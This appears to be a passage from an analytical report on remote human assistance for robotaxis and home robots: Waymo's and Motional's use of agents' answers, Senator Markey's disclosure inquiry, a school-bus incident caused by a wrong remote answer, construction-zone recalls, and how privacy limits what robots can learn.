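Waymo's letter and its two public explanations do not establish that the company trains its cars on the agents' answers. Waymo says in the letter that it logs all interactions and audits them regularly, and that software improvements have reduced requests per mile. It does not say that the answers produced those improvements. The only training use the letter describes is for new agents, who practise on playbacks of real events.

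Waymo may still train its cars on the answers without having said so. But someone would first have to decide which answers are right and pair them with the sensor data, so Waymo's requests alone are not evidence that robots learn from asking. Waymo's better-documented source of rare scenes is the search through driving logs described earlier, which does not depend on a car having asked.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, comes closer to describing a learning loop. When one of its cars meets something unusual, it stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who approves it or suggests a different path. Motional writes that these reviewed paths "can become high-confidence training data" meant to reduce the need for help. It also reports that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now.

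The drop in the share of interactions that concern obstacles is encouraging but hard to interpret. Motional credits better lane changes and other avoidance skills, but doesn't say how much of the improvement came from agents' answers and how much from ordinary engineering. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of interaction grew. If Motional had 1,000 interactions in 2022 and has 15,000 now, 900 obstacle interactions would have been 90% of the total then and would be 6% now.

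The content of an answer also limits what a car could learn from it. A yes or no labels one scene. A proposed path is closer to a demonstration, although it shows only where to go, not how to steer or brake. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Those requests have no human answer, but they record moments when the software was uncertain, which could help in choosing scenes to label later.

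### What seven companies would not disclose

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles call for remote assistance and what proportion of those sessions change the vehicle's plan. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published in March, reports that every company refused to disclose how often its operators intervene, and the companies' replies confirm this.

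| Company | Reply on how often vehicles ask | Stated use of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | "Varies", with no number | Improving the product and internal policies |
| May Mobility | Withheld as confidential | Reviewing and training its agents |
| Motional | Shares for one kind of request, no rate | Safety analysis; possible training data |
| Nuro | No number | Safety analysis and "continuous improvement" |
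| Tesla | Leaves the question out | Audits and incident reviews |
| Waymo | Withheld as a trade secret; says the rate per mile is falling | Audits and incident reviews |
| Zoox | No number | Reviews and audits where needed |

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars send requests even when they could proceed and usually resolve the situation before anyone answers. This is a reasonable objection to publishing only the raw number, but it does not apply to the second half of Markey's question, about sessions that changed the car's plan. Waymo also declined to answer that part.

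Without knowing how often agents answer, nobody outside the companies can estimate what an answer costs. Suppose each answer takes a Waymo agent 30 seconds. The published staffing figures would then fit a fleet that gets an answer about every 6 miles, if agents spend half their time answering, or about every 57 miles, if they spend 5% of it.

Even if the companies published the rate, coverage would remain unknown because, as in the 1-in-2,000 example, requests do not show the situations in which a car failed to ask. Someone would have to count those from another source, such as an audit of recordings or a city's list of road closures. For the same reason, a falling rate of requests could mean that the cars have learned to handle more situations, or that they have become confident in situations they still get wrong.

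Markey's office also criticises differences in signal delay between the companies, but these matter less for advice of this kind. Even the longest delay in its report, May Mobility's worst case of half a second, is short compared with the time a person needs to understand a scene. In a letter to the head of the US road safety regulator, Markey (2026) accepts that remote operators may be an important safeguard and asks for an investigation into how companies use them. His office announced on 31 March 2026 that he was preparing a bill with "robust reporting requirements", which could supply some of the missing figures.

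### When many cars ask at once

A question that is rare for one car can become common across a fleet within minutes. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

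Average staffing is a poor guide to how long cars wait for help on such a day. Suppose 300 cars asked at the same moment, each answer took 30 seconds, and all 70 agents were free and had the right certificate. The last car would get its answer after two and a half minutes. The actual figures are unknown. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

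Most of these answers would also have added little to a training set, since dark junctions are much alike. A limit on requests per car would not have prevented the backlog, because each car may have sent only one or two. The fleet would have needed to detect that its cars were all sending requests about the same thing, so that one answer could serve many of them. Waymo has moved in that direction and now sends its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

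### A school bus and a wrong answer

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that state officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and a recall that December.

Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator Markey wrote to, attributes the behaviour it covers to software (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). An update released in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of the way. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.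 The filing does not mention remote agents, so it provides no evidence that wrong answers from them caused those incidents.

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent gave a robotaxi a wrong answer, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three other vehicles drove past. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After one more vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and nobody was hurt.

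The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In its account, it does not say why the agent answered as they did, what the agent's screen showed, or what the car would have done without a reply. The NTSB also mentions a similar incident on 14 January but describes no remote assistance there.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed, but neither seems likely. The signals stayed on throughout, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw. The agent was also in Michigan, whereas the Waymo agents without US licences work abroad.

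However, the office is right that the case casts doubt on a safeguard all seven companies describe, the vehicle's ability to ignore unsafe advice. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself. In this case, the car was already doing the right thing when it asked, and it would have obeyed the law by waiting.

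A second opinion could help when one of the two answers to a question is much more dangerous. The system could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, while a single "Yes" would be enough to keep it waiting. This would take a few more seconds of an agent's time, and it would not correct a mistake that both agents made.

If Waymo trained on agents' answers, this one would be a false label for a rare and dangerous scene. People could discover the mistake because the school bus had its own cameras, which record vehicles that fail to stop. Most rare situations have no such independent record, so a wrong answer that causes no visible harm could stay in a dataset indefinitely. We also can't calculate an error rate from this case, because the number of similar questions that agents answered correctly is not public.

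### Construction zones the cars did not recognise

The construction-zone recall of June 2026 raises a different problem, because a robot cannot ask about a hazard that it fails to notice. The recall covered 3,871 cars. In the first version of its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of incidents:

- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past" signs closing the ramps to planned motorway construction zones.
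- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars entered lanes under construction on 18 May by driving between the cones that closed them off. The software had given priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Neither this version nor the amended filing of 2 July states whether any of the cars asked for help. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so the signs probably gave them no reason to ask, although they may have asked about something else. Under the explanation for the Bay Area, some cars may have recognised the construction zone but ranked another danger higher. Those cars might have been able to ask, but the filings do not establish whether an agent would have answered in time.

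These incidents show how narrow an example of successful asking can be. In 2024, Waymo used a construction site with unusual cones to explain when a car might contact an agent. The car in that example had detected that the cones were unusual. Cars that drive between cones at motorway speed may have encountered almost the same objects without detecting a problem.

The incidents also came in groups, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars that run the same software are likely to share blind spots, so adding cars produces more failures of the same kind but not necessarily more questions about them.

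According to the amended filing, the remedy helps the car recognise construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved the identification of planned construction zones and enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters one. Slowing down should give a remote agent more time to respond. But help that begins after the car has entered a zone can't prevent it from entering, and identifying planned zones helps only with those that have been announced.

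The problem returned within months of the June remedy. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned the company's cars from its freeways in November 2026. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative account that cites the filings, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. These incidents may have had different causes from those in spring.

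AutoSpies also describes a crash on 8 May in which an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. The car should have asked whether the officer had released it, which would have required it to have stored the earlier signal. Asking only whether the junction was clear might not have helped, because an agent looking at that moment might not have seen the officer either.

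### A home robot whose owner books the lesson

Home robots face a greater variety of objects and tasks than robotaxis do, and they have no city-wide log of similar scenes to search. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, for $20,000 or a monthly subscription. It planned the first deliveries to US customers for 2026. The company's product page offered an Expert Mode for chores that NEO cannot do. The owner schedules a session in which a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras and steers it through the task. The recording also gives 1X training data.

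Unlike a robot that asks for demonstrations, this one relies on its owner to identify the gap. The owner chooses the task and the time, so the robot does not need to estimate its own uncertainty. The arrangement also differs from the usual human-gated one because one person requests a demonstration and another gives it.

Leaving the choice to the owner has advantages over the triggers described earlier. An owner knows that the household's old coffee machine has a stiff lever, even if NEO's software would treat it as an ordinary machine. The employee can prepare for the session, and no robot has to wait mid-task while someone finds the right screen. This could work well for gaps that people can name in advance, such as a chore missing from the training data.

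Booked sessions are poorly suited to sudden events, such as a cup slipping, because the owner can't predict when they will happen. If a cup slips while the employee is steering, the recording shows a recovery from a person's mistake rather than one of NEO's own. The employee could stage a slip, but the owner would have to agree to the risk of a broken cup. A robot that detects its own trouble could instead save a record of what happened and suggest it as the subject of the next session. The owner would still control when a stranger connects.

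Showing that the sessions work would require data on how many sessions NEO needs before it can do a chore alone, and whether it can then do that chore in other homes. A chore completed during a session does not show either, because the employee was steering the robot.

### What privacy keeps out of the data

A remote worker who steers a robot through a home can see family photographs, medicines, letters and the people who live there. When orders opened, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal* that an employee could not take control without the owner's approval, that owners could put parts of the home off limits, and that software could blur people in the picture. These protections are sensible, but they also determine which behaviours the robot can learn from remote sessions.

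Suppose 40 of every 1,000 homes have a particular hazard, such as an oxygen tube running across the floor to a patient's bed, and 300 of the 1,000 agree to recorded sessions. If families with the hazard agree as often as others, about 12 of the homes that agree will have it. If only one in 20 of the affected families agrees, the number falls to two. Adding more customers of the same kind would produce many more recordings of ordinary kitchens but few of homes with a patient. Improving when the robot asks cannot correct this imbalance, because the robot is not allowed to record the answer in homes that have not agreed.

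Off-limits areas have the same effect in homes whose owners have agreed. An owner might exclude the bathroom, where people are especially likely to slip on a wet floor. Blurring can also remove what the robot needs to learn from. To hand a cup to someone whose hands shake, the robot has to see how the hands move, and that information is lost if the stored recording is blurred as well as the employee's view. Consent is also harder to obtain for unexpected events, because the owner may have agreed to a session on folding laundry an hour before a visitor or a neighbour's child walks in.

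Robotaxi companies face a milder version of the same limits, since most of what their cars need to learn happens on public roads. In their letters to Markey, Motional says that its agents cannot access cabin cameras or sound, and May Mobility says that it does not keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends. Tesla's vehicle data are inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires access. A rule like Tesla's could preserve data from a crash but not from a near miss that nobody noticed, and a robot could learn a recovery from a near miss without anyone having been hurt.

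Companies could reduce some of these gaps without pressing reluctant families to agree. They could pay people to stage unusual situations in test homes, or show an owner exactly what one recording contains and ask permission to keep it. With the second method, the owner could judge a real scene instead of giving general consent in advance. But each example would require another question, and the owner might well refuse.
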